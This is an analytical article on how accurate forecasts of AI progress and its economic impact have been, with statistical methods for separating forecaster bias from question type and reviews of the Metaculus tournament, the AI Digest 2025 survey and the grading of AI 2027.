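| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

All four groups expected growth until 2030 to stay roughly at its average over the previous five years, about 2.4%. The economists' most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The economists were not unusually pessimistic about growth, since eight of nine forecasts for the same years by government agencies, companies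 and other institutions were between 1.9% and 2.1%.

The groups disagreed more about what very capable AI would do in the long run. Economists and AI experts gave almost the same chance of moderate or rapid progress. Assuming rapid progress, however, AI experts expected growth of 5.3% by the late 2040s and unemployment of 8% in 2050, while economists expected 3.5% and 6%. If AI experts predict impact too early, these figures suggest that the cause is their view of how AI will affect the economy, not their expectations of AI progress. But the difference in growth by 2030 is only 0.4 percentage points, and the difference by 2050 assumes a scenario that most respondents thought unlikely.

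Assuming rapid progress, superforecasters expected generative AI to assist with 33% of working hours in 2050, much less than economists (62%) or AI experts (60%) expected. For 2030, without assuming any scenario, economists expected 10.1% and the LEAP experts 18%. LEAP gave a higher starting figure for 2024, 4.1% instead of 3.35%, but that explains only part of the difference. LEAP found no general difference between economists and other experts, so the rest may come from the wording, the sample or the dates of the two surveys.

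The groups may agree less closely than the table suggests. Karger and colleagues displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, and they acknowledge that respondents may have kept their answers too close to it. If everybody sees that growth has been 2.4% and answers 2.5%, different groups will seem to hold the same view even if they don't.

The respondents may also be unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. They also sent about 2,200 invitations, including some duplicates, to people in the AI industry and received 30 completed surveys. The survey took about eight hours. Experts received $100 an hour, and there were $500 prizes for the best written explanations, but nobody was paid for accuracy. Respondents therefore had neither a chief executive's reason to exaggerate nor a tournament forecaster's reason to be careful.

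### What forecasters disagree about

Two people can disagree about economic growth because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect different effects from the same progress. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreement about AI and growth is mainly about the AI. Karger and colleagues divided the variance of the forecasts (how spread out they are) into four parts and reached the opposite conclusion. They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters, who each predict growth in 2030 under rapid progress and under slower progress (the slow and moderate scenarios combined).

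| Forecaster | Scenario | Probability | Mean growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid | 40% | 8.0% | 0.9 points |
| A | Slower | 60% | 2.0% | 0.6 points |
| B | Rapid | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9 points |
| B | Slower | 90% | 2.4% | 0.6 points |

The first step is to average the growth forecasts for each scenario. A gives rapid progress a probability of 40% and B gives it 10%, for an average of 25%. A's growth forecast therefore gets 80% of the weight and B's gets 20%, so average growth under rapid progress is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6, or 7.6%. For slower progress, A gets 40% of the weight and B gets 60%, which gives average growth of 2.24%. The difference between the scenarios is 5.36 percentage points.

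Not knowing which scenario will happen adds 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36², or about 5.39, to the variance. Part of this is each forecaster's own uncertainty. A's probabilities contribute 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and B's contribute 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and their average, 0.165, multiplied by 5.36² is 4.74. The rest is disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. Each forecaster's probability is 0.15 away from the average of 0.25, and 0.15² × 5.36² is 0.65.

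The remaining variance is within the scenarios. Even if both forecasters knew that progress would be rapid, each would still be unsure about growth, and they would disagree with each other. Averaged across the scenarios, their own uncertainty adds 0.47 and their disagreement adds 0.19, which brings the total variance to 6.05. The table gives each part as a share of the total, next to the result for the real economists' forecasts of growth to 2030.

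| Source of variance | Invented forecasters | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 11% | 0.3% |
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% |

The invented forecasters disagree mainly about how likely rapid progress is. Among the economists, disagreement about growth within a scenario is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about the chance of rapid progress. The gap is even larger for labour force participation in 2050, where disagreement within a scenario accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 0.2%.

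Economists do disagree about the pace of AI progress. A quarter of them put the chance of slow progress at about 17% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. This disagreement contributes little to the variance because they expect pace to have little effect on growth. The calculation multiplies the spread of the probabilities by the square of the difference in growth between the scenarios. That difference was 5.36 points for the invented forecasters but only about one point for the economists. If it were ten points for the economists, the same spread of probabilities would contribute about a hundred times as much variance, and disagreement about pace would probably outweigh disagreement about effects.

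Cunningham's conclusion may therefore hold for a wider range of people. Somebody who expects AI to raise growth to 20% a year disagrees greatly with somebody who thinks such AI is decades away. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample and scenarios may leave out the most extreme views in the AI industry. Those views are behind many of the boldest public claims about impact.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios may also exaggerate the result. An economist who expects slow progress will predict lower growth in the combined scenario than one who expects moderate progress, and the method counts this as disagreement about effects when it is really about pace. The economists' median growth forecasts were 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. Based on those medians and the spread of the economists' probabilities, roughly a seventh of the apparent disagreement about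 effects may be of this kind. If that portion were counted as disagreement about pace, disagreement about effects would still be several times as large as disagreement about pace.

The result is somewhat uncertain, partly because Karger and colleagues did not ask for a full range of outcomes under slower progress and instead inferred one from the other answers. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of economists gave inconsistent answers, which had to be left out. The scenarios also combine progress in software with progress in robotics, so two people considering the same scenario may imagine different machines. The written explanations suggest that most of those who departed from the descriptions assumed faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

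The largest part of the variance in the economists' forecasts came from each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario, not from disagreement between economists. For growth to 2030, this uncertainty made up nearly 80% of the total. Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the variance across LEAP's first questions. Those questions were more often about AI itself, where people have less history to agree on. In both studies, a single date or number leaves out much of what a forecaster believes, and one wrong forecast is weak evidence about the forecaster's profession.

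Expectations of AI progress can also rise without changing forecasts of its economic effects. In February 2026, LEAP's respondents gave rapid progress a higher probability than respondents in the study of economists and AI experts had, but the two groups' economic forecasts were nearly the same.

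## How to separate the forecaster from the question

An invented example shows how much the mix of forecasters can matter. The errors are in years, positive for late forecasts and negative for early ones.

| Group | Average error on benchmarks | Average error on impact | Share of benchmark forecasts | Share of impact forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament forecasters | +3 | +1 | 90% | 10% |
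| Executives | −1 | −3 | 10% | 90% |

When pooled, the benchmark forecasts are 2.6 years late on average (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1) and the impact forecasts are 2.6 years early (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3). But the tournament forecasters are late on both kinds of question and the executives are early on both, so neither group shows the pooled pattern of being late on benchmarks and early on impact.

The gap between the two pooled averages is 5.2 years. Each group's error is 2 years earlier on impact questions than on benchmark questions, so the type of question accounts for 2 years of the gap. The other 3.2 years come from who answered. The tournament forecasters' share of the answers drops by 80 percentage points from benchmarks to impact, and on either kind of question their errors are 4 years later than the executives' (0.8 × 4 = 3.2). The calculation can't show why the groups differ, but temperament,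 knowledge or incentives could be the reason.

Social scientists call this a Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published her version in 1955 to find out how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from differences in age, race and sex. In 1973, the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version based on regression. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, are wary of the joint name because the two methods are identical only in special cases. They also point out that Kitagawa's method needs only group averages, which helps when individual answers are confidential.

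The split is this clean only because both groups' errors change by the same 2 years between question types. If the executives were 7 years early on impact instead of 3, the gap would be 8.8 years. The type of question would account for 2.4 years of that gap with the benchmark mix of forecasters (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6), but 5.6 years with the impact mix (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 6). *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) warns that the choice can change the result a great deal when the two causes interact. Averaging the two answers, as Kitagawa did, gives 4 years. Reporting the 3.2-year difference between them separately is more informative, since executives who exaggerate mainly about impact would produce this kind of interaction.

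### Years, scores and jobs on one scale

The percentile at which the outcome fell in the forecaster's own distribution works as a measure for questions about dates, next year's best test score or the number of jobs for translators, whereas error in years only works for dates. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) explains that if forecasts are well calibrated, outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles, with a tenth below the 10th percentile, half below the median and so on.

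The analyst also has to align the percentiles so that anything above 50% means the forecast was late. Test scores need no change, since a surprisingly high score means the forecaster expected too little. For a date, the analyst subtracts the percentile from 100%, because a surprisingly early date means AI moved faster than expected. The analyst does the same for employment if the question is about jobs lost to AI.

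For example, a forecaster's median for next year's best score is 60%, her 75th percentile is 70% and her 90th is 80%. The actual score is 76%, six tenths of the way from her 75th percentile to her 90th. That puts it at her 84th percentile, so her forecast was late. She also predicts when a fifth of law firms will use AI to draft contracts, with a median of 2025 and a 75th percentile of 2027. It happens in 2026, at about the 62nd percentile of her dates. Because later dates mean slower progress, we subtract this percentile from 100%, which gives 38%, so this forecast was early.

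A yes-or-no forecast gives a range of percentiles instead of a single one. If someone gives an event probability p and it happens, the outcome is in the top p of their distribution, and the middle of that range is 1 − p/2. If it doesn't happen, the middle is (1 − p)/2. These midpoints average 50% for a forecaster whose probabilities are accurate. By this measure, the Mathematical Olympiad result was at about the 99th percentile for the superforecasters, who had given it 2.3%, and the 96th for the domain experts, who had given it 8.6%.

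Forecasters can be overconfident even when the average is near 50%. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021), eight of 16 numerical questions resolved with faster progress than forecast and eight with slower progress, so the forecasts didn't lean in either direction. But only two of the outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have been, which means the forecasters were overconfident.

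The percentile also doesn't measure the size of an error. A forecaster who was almost certain that an event would happen in June can score 99% when it happens in April, while one with no firm view can be wrong by ten years and score 70%. Analysts should therefore also report errors in years or points.

Executives usually give a single date or number, without percentiles. The simplest solution is to record only whether each forecast was early or late, and to reduce the tournament forecasters' answers to their medians so that the same method applies to everyone. If the executives' dates are also medians, about half of them should be later than the actual event. But if an executive names a date by which she is 90% sure of success, that date should be late nine times out of ten, so interpreting the results requires knowing which kind of date she gave.

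For dates, the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted one keeps more information. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider et al., 2018), a paper on predicting how long patients will live, notes that an error of three months is small in a forecast of 120 months and large in a forecast of one month, and suggests comparing logarithms. On that scale, predicting six months for a product that takes a year is as large an error as predicting five years for one that takes ten. An analyst could also assume a spread around the executive's date, based on similar past forecasts, and calculate a percentile from it, but the result would depend on that assumption.

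### A regression with forecasters and questions

When people from both groups answer both kinds of question, a regression can estimate the effects together. Let y be the error of forecaster i on question j, either in years or as the percentile minus 50:

y_ij = α + β·Impact_j + γ·Executive_i + δ·(Impact_j × Executive_i) + u_i + v_j + e_ij

Impact is 1 for an impact question and 0 for a benchmark question. Executive is 1 for an executive and 0 for a tournament forecaster.

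| Coefficient | What it tests | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Whether tournament forecasters are late or early on benchmarks | +3 |
| β | Whether tournament forecasters' errors differ between benchmarks and impact | −2 |
| γ | Whether executives' errors on benchmarks differ from tournament forecasters' | −4 |
| δ | Whether the change from benchmarks to impact is different for executives | 0 |

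The change for executives is β + δ. If β is clearly negative and δ is close to zero, both groups' errors shift in the early direction on impact questions, which suggests that the questions explain the shift. A negative δ would fit the incentive explanation, because executives have more to gain from bold claims about impact than about test scores. It would also fit the explanation that executives know less about how their customers work.

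The term u_i is forecaster i's usual bias, and v_j is the surprise that all forecasters share on question j, as when Google published Minerva on the day the MATH question closed. The last term, e_ij, is the remainder. The model should treat u and v as random draws from wider populations of forecasters and questions. If it gave each question a fixed constant instead, β could not be separated from those constants, because each question is of only one kind.

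Leaving out v_j makes the results look far more certain than they are. Suppose the shared surprises have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and individual differences have a standard deviation of 10. If 1,000 forecasts cover seven questions, the variance of their average is 900/7 + 100/1,000, or about 129, and the standard error is about 11 points. An analyst who treated the forecasts as independent would calculate a standard error of 1 point. The 1,000 forecasts contain about as much information as eight independent ones, and collecting a million forecasts on the same questions would hardly reduce the standard error.

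β is harder to estimate because the seven questions are split between four on benchmarks and three on impact. The standard error of the difference is then about 23 points, so even a difference of 40 points could be due to chance. The uncertainty is larger if the questions depend on the same advances, as the four AI questions in the XPT did.

Psychologists have the same problem when many people respond to a few words or pictures. If the analysis doesn't treat the words or pictures as a random sample, adding participants raises the false positive rate, which can approach 100%, according to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019). Adding participants can also do little to help detect a real effect. In simulations from *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024), an online experiment with 20 items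 had less than a 60% chance of detecting one effect even with 96 participants, but with 90 items, 45 participants were enough for a chance above 80%.

A shortage of questions matters less when comparing groups. If executives and tournament forecasters answer the same seven questions, a shared surprise shifts both groups' errors equally and cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's error from the other's. A study with few questions and many people can therefore provide some information about γ, at least for those questions, but very little about β.

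### Events that have not happened yet

Until an event happens, only forecasts whose dates have passed can be called wrong, and all of those were too early. Forecasts of slow effects will therefore look too early, no matter who made them.

Suppose ten people each name a different year from 2021 to 2030 for a benchmark result, and do the same for an economic effect. The benchmark result arrives in 2025, so four people were early, one was right and five were late. The economic effect has not arrived by the end of 2025, so five people were early and the other five can't be scored yet. A count then would show nearly balanced errors on benchmarks and only early errors on impact. If the effect arrives in 2026, four of the remaining five will have been late, and the contrast will disappear.

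Counting only the events that have happened creates the opposite distortion. Dillon found 41 Metaculus questions that asked when some AI development would occur, and seven of the developments had occurred. Six of the seven came sooner than the median forecast, which makes the forecasters' dates seem too late. But as with LEAP's first results, forecasts that are too late are the first to be proved wrong, so Dillon also checked how many developments the forecasters had expected by the time of the count.

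| Chance given to the event happening by the time of the check | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

Even at the bottom of each range, the forecasts for the first 11 questions implied 5.75 events (5 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25), but only four occurred. If anything, the forecasters expected these events slightly too soon. Dillon put little weight on the result because the sample was small and one of the events counted as not occurring may have happened.

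Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a study ends and some patients are still alive. They know only the minimum time those patients survived, and call such data censored. The same method works for forecasts of dates, because the percentile defined above is the chance the forecaster gave to the event happening later than it did. If she gave it a 75% chance of happening by now and it hasn't, her final percentile must be below 25%, so her forecast was early whatever happens next. If she gave it only a 10% chance, her percentile could be anywhere below 90%, so we learn very little about her forecast.

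Haider and colleagues spread each censored case evenly over its remaining possible range. They sort percentiles into ten equal bands, so a case that must be below 25% counts as 0.4 of a case in each of the two lowest bands and 0.2 in the third. This avoids counting every unresolved forecast as an error, but it assumes that the forecaster is well calibrated about the part still to come. They warn that if enough cases are censored early, any forecaster will look well calibrated, so a study that closed after a year with most of its impact questions open could miss a real bias. A regression for censored data is safer because it uses each open forecast only as an upper limit on y, though it still assumes a shape for the errors.

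*X-CAL* (2021) gives a formula for scoring forecasts with censored outcomes. Until the event happens, the penalty is the area under F(z)² up to today, where F(z) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by time z, in years. Someone who was certain of a date two years ago has a penalty of 2. Someone who gave that date a 50% chance, and put the rest of the probability in the future, has a penalty of 0.5. Someone who said it would never happen has no penalty, so a ranking based on open questions will favour sceptics.

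These methods also assume that a question is open because the event has not happened. A man who wrote many of the AI questions on Metaculus told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 overdue questions within weeks, but 18 months later he had not done so. Somebody has to check the overdue questions before an analyst can treat them as censored.

### Choosing and pairing the questions

Forecasters on most platforms choose which questions to answer. Scoring rules ignore that choice, as Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*. If enthusiasts in a group answer the impact questions and sceptics skip them, a change in who answered will look like an effect of the question type. The best remedy is to have every forecaster answer every question, or to assign questions at random. When some answers are still missing, Bosse and colleagues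 recommend comparing forecasters in pairs, using the questions both answered.

Deadlines should match too. If the benchmark questions close in one year and the impact questions in five, nobody can tell whether a difference in error comes from the subject or the longer wait. Question formats should also match. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports that users of Metaculus and PredictionBook, another website that records forecasts, tended to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve as yes. If impact questions ask whether something will happen and benchmark questions ask for a score, that tendency alone could lead forecasters to predict impact too early.

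Researchers can also pair each benchmark question with an impact question from the same field. For example, one question could be about the best score on a fixed set of medical scans, and the other about the share of scans that hospitals process without a radiologist. An unexpected advance in reading images affects both answers, so subtracting one forecast error from the other removes much of its effect. If field-wide surprises have a standard deviation of 25 points and surprises specific to one question have a standard deviation of 15, the difference in average error between 20 benchmark questions and 20 impact questions from unrelated fields has a standard error of 9.2 points. With 20 pairs, the standard error falls to 4.7. Without pairing, the same precision would take about 76 questions of each kind.

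Conditional questions show where an impact forecast went wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will score above 80% on a test of customer-service problems by the end of next year. If it does, she expects 12% of large firms to have closed a call centre because of AI. If it doesn't, she expects 6%. Her overall forecast is 7.8% (0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 6). AI then passes 80%, and 7% of large firms close a call centre because of it.

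Her overall forecast of impact was nearly right, but only because two errors offset each other. She thought a high score was unlikely, and she expected it to have much more effect than it did. Someone comparing only her two unconditional forecasts would see that she underestimated progress on the benchmark and was almost accurate on impact, but would miss that she overestimated the effect of a high score. It is also easier to judge whether a test score has been reached than whether one of the broad scenarios that Karger and colleagues used has occurred.

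Only forecasts for the condition that comes true can be scored, so the threshold should be one that forecasters consider neither very likely nor very unlikely. The answers also don't measure cause and effect. A high score and closures may occur together because heavy investment in AI leads to both.

### A study that includes executives

LEAP lacks confidential forecasts from company heads. To get them, a research institute could try to recruit 60 senior executives from firms that sell AI, along with 60 tournament forecasters, 60 machine-learning researchers and 60 economists. It would write 40 pairs of questions and give each person ten pairs at random, so that people could not choose their subjects and would need no more than a few hours. Half of the pairs would close after one year and half after three.

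Everyone would give at least five percentiles for each quantity or date, and a proper scoring rule would determine the rewards. Small payments would mean little to chief executives, so the institute could donate the money to charities they choose and privately tell each executive how they ranked. An independent body would hold the names, and the institute would publish only group averages. The institute would not ask executives about their own companies, since they could influence the answer or might have a legal duty not to disclose it.

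To test incentives directly, the institute would ask the executives to agree to either of two conditions, then assign them at random. Half would answer in confidence, and half would know that their forecasts would be published under their names. Because the assignment is random, publicity would be the likely cause if the public forecasts were clearly earlier. With 30 people in each half and habitual leans that have a standard deviation of about 15 points, the difference between the halves would have a standard error of roughly 4 points. The study would probably detect a difference of 12 points and miss one of 5.

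If the executives forecast equally early dates in confidence and in public, they might believe their public forecasts. They might also distrust the promise of confidentiality, or repeat their usual answer out of habit, as Tetlock's prominent experts may have done. Some would have an assistant answer for them, so an interviewer should take the answers in person.

Recruitment would be the hardest part. Few of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed their survey, and executives who make extreme claims may be the least willing to be scored. Their public claims are available whether or not they take part, so before sending invitations, the institute could collect every dated claim that each executive had made in the previous two years. If those who accepted had publicly named later dates than those who refused, the sample would be too moderate, and the size of the difference would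 help the institute estimate the bias.

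## The same forecasters on both kinds of question

Few groups have forecast both benchmarks and impact and later had their answers scored. Metaculus users did so in a tournament with cash prizes. Several hundred followers of AI Digest, a site that explains and demonstrates AI, also did so. A much smaller group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. None of these allows a perfect comparison of the same forecasters on both kinds of question, but each covers both kinds under one set of rules.

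### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

In 2019 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously, and Javier Prieto analysed them for Open Philanthropy (2023). Some questions were about the best scores on machine-learning benchmarks. Others were about computing power, such as the total capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, or about how many papers researchers would post in a given subfield. The rest were about economic indicators, such as the stock-market value of certain technology companies.

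Prieto scored Metaculus's combined forecast at the time each question closed by the percentile of the forecast distribution where the outcome fell. The forecasts showed no sign of bias across all 69 questions, but the categories differed. Forecasts were late on benchmarks and early on computing power and papers. They were slightly early on economic indicators, but that could easily have been chance.

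In a regression, the other three categories all differed from benchmarks with p-values below 0.01. Prieto was less sure of the difference between benchmarks and economic indicators because their 95% confidence intervals overlapped by 2 percentage points. This overlap is a minor concern, since two equally wide intervals that only just touch imply a p-value of about 0.006. A more serious problem is that both tests treat the questions as independent, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

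Prieto writes that the results are consistent with AI doing surprisingly well on benchmarks while attention and real-world impact lag behind, but he also gives reasons to doubt this. The fastest supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the top ones lack the graphics chips that AI developers use. Over six months, the number of new papers may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, so they provide little evidence about the period in which AI came into wide use.

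Computing power and papers don't really measure impact either, since companies need computing power to build AI and papers describe the research. Only the economic indicators come close, but share prices also depend on interest rates and on profits unrelated to AI. The tournament therefore gives fairly good evidence that its forecasters were late on benchmarks, but hardly any evidence that they were early on impact.

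Prieto's analysis also can't show that any individual made both errors, because it scored only the combined forecast of the 25 to 100 people who answered each question. The contrast between categories could therefore come from different mixes of people answering each category. Incentives are a less likely explanation. The prizes rewarded accuracy in every category, so nobody had an obvious reason to be cautious about benchmarks and bold about everything else.

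The prizes may not have made the forecasters much more careful. Their forecasts scored 0.70 on average, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. Treating every value in the range as equally likely scores zero, and about 70% of the forecasts did better than that. This share is less bad than it sounds, because even a perfect forecaster sometimes sees an unlikely outcome. For example, the best possible forecast of the number of heads in three coin tosses gives one and two heads a 37.5% chance each, and it beats equal odds only 75% of the time. The early forecasts, however, were often badly wrong. When an outcome fell below the median, it fell below the 10th percentile more than half the time, which should happen only a fifth of the time.

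An earlier Metaculus tournament, in late 2019 and early 2020, showed no bias. Its participants were a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, and they averaged 1.77 on the questions with numerical answers. Only 34 questions had resolved, too few to compare categories, so the result doesn't show that better forecasters avoid the problem. The later tournament also showed no bias until Prieto separated the categories, so the two results are compatible.

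### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It had 421 respondents, who came mostly through AI Digest's mailing list and social media. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every cognitive task by 2030. The machine-learning researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed at about the same time gave 2042, but their question was not limited to cognitive tasks.

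These respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 were not early on every question, as they should have been if forecasters differ mainly in how much they expect of AI.

| Question | Latest figure in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Very small |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Early |
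| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Late |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Late |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Late |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | Early |

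The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because two errors offset each other. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from a previous record of 2%. The median forecast was roughly 30 percentage points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. The two groups presumably had much the same temperament, so the news mostly explains why the later forecasts were higher.

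Some of the starting figures given to respondents were also wrong. The best score on Cybench was listed as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have given 72%, which is still 10 points too low, so the old figure accounts for about half of the error. In their written reasons, some respondents pointed to the difficulty of the tasks but did not consider how fast scores had been rising. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny that might follow.

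The starting figure for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high. Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's 71.7% because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, and their question allowed only one. The best score that counted was 62%. Faulty problems may also have held scores down. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faults did not strictly limit scores, since Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems, but they make it harder to blame the one clearly early benchmark forecast on enthusiasm.

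For OSWorld, the forecast and the outcome refer to somewhat different tests, because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and a tenth of all tasks depend on live web pages.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their average scores were −0.014 and +0.059 on a scale where higher is better (p = 0.39). Recruiting only one of these groups would have changed the forecasts but probably not made them more accurate.

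### Revenue and public concern

The revenue forecast was the survey's largest miss in money or percentage points, partly because respondents were given an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, included OpenAI's annualized revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion. The old figure can therefore explain about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025, while many respondents wrote that they were assuming it would double or triple.

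A respondent might also have confused annualized revenue with the total for the year, which would be lower for a growing company. Epoch AI read 33 explanations of respondents' revenue forecasts and found that nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two clearly referred to the full year. The other 22 could have referred to either. But someone who multiplied the survey's annualized figures by an expected growth rate would have reached the same answer under either reading.

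The respondents knew they were uncertain but misjudged how much. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, depending on the benchmark, compared with 73% for public concern and only 58% for revenue.

AI Digest measured public concern with a monthly Gallup poll that asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. The median forecaster expected 2% to name computers or technology, about the share that named crime or education in April 2025. The actual figure was 0.625%, or about six people in a sample of 1,000. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters picked a round number. But some of those who forecast more than 5% expected AI to have visible effects on jobs, so their forecasts of public concern were too high because they overestimated those effects.

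The Gallup question is also a strict measure of concern about AI, because a person can worry about AI much more than a year ago and still name inflation or immigration. If AI Digest had asked whether Americans were more worried about AI than before, the same respondents might not have been early.

Every question was optional, and fewer people answered the later ones. RE-Bench received 380 answers, but revenue and public concern received only 317 each. The missing answers are unlikely to have changed the direction of either error. If the 63 missing people had all forecast more revenue than anyone who answered, the median would have risen only to the 60th percentile of the existing answers. If all 63 had given very low forecasts of public concern, that median would have fallen to the 40th percentile, which was probably still at least 1%, given how many people chose 1% or 2%.

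The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models, which fits neither category well. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher level for cybersecurity and 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and both levels rose. They gave only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that last question unresolved. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. That means respondents expected the rise too late, but only if the new framework's "high" level is close enough to the old one to count.

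### What the authors of AI 2027 got wrong

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and its forecasters graded their predictions for that year in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, they estimated how fast it was changing compared with the scenario, so a pace of 50% means that a change the scenario completes in one year would take two. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and got an overall pace of about 65%. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

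The scenario predicted faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than occurred. It had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. For METR's time horizons, the result depends on which of the forecasters' two published versions is used. Horizons at an 80% success rate were growing at 104% of the pace in a central run of their forecasting model, which would make the forecast on time. They were growing at only 66% of the pace in a graph the forecasters had also published, which would make it early, but that graph contained an error.

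OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario, reaching about $20 billion a year on an annualized basis, compared with $18 billion for its fictional counterpart. Its valuation rose more slowly. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario was published, and the scenario forecast that a leading company would be worth $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October. Although valuations depend on what investors expect a company to earn, those of private companies change mainly when they sell shares, so a delay of a few months may only reflect when the sale took place.

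AI 2027 also forecast a productivity measure, how much AI would speed up research on AI software. Its authors now judge progress on this measure to be well behind the forecast, mainly because they had overestimated the speed-up at the start. They lowered their estimate after METR published an experiment on experienced programmers, and by the end of 2025 they thought the speed-up had only just reached the level they had originally assumed for the beginning of the year. Suppose a scenario has the speed-up growing from 30% to 50% over a year, but it actually grows from 10% to 30%. The speed-up grew by the predicted 20 points, but it ended the year at the scenario's starting level, so its pace counts as zero. One author, replying to a reader in the comments on the AI Futures Project's site, said that this arguably makes the grade too harsh.

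A scenario also differs from a set of median forecasts, which is what a tournament would have scored. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for AI that codes better than any human, about three years later than the scenario depicts. Events can therefore happen later than in the scenario even if his forecast was accurate or too late.

The AI Digest survey recorded some of the same group's median forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) reports that three staff members who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was 41st overall but eighth among the 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced o3. Compared with other respondents, the three did particularly well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose less than the median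 forecast. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high. Evidently they could be more optimistic than other people about one benchmark and also more realistic about public opinion. However, they chose to share their names, and staff who had done badly may have been less willing to.

### Results so far for 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put reality at 70% to 90% of its pace. Some of the rise from the earlier grade comes from dropping old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, when SWE-bench scores fell short of the forecast. The forecasters now call their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error. Like AI Digest, they had expected attention to show up in a particular survey, and it hasn't. They still think that AI is much more prominent than it was a year ago and that they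 may have chosen the wrong measure.

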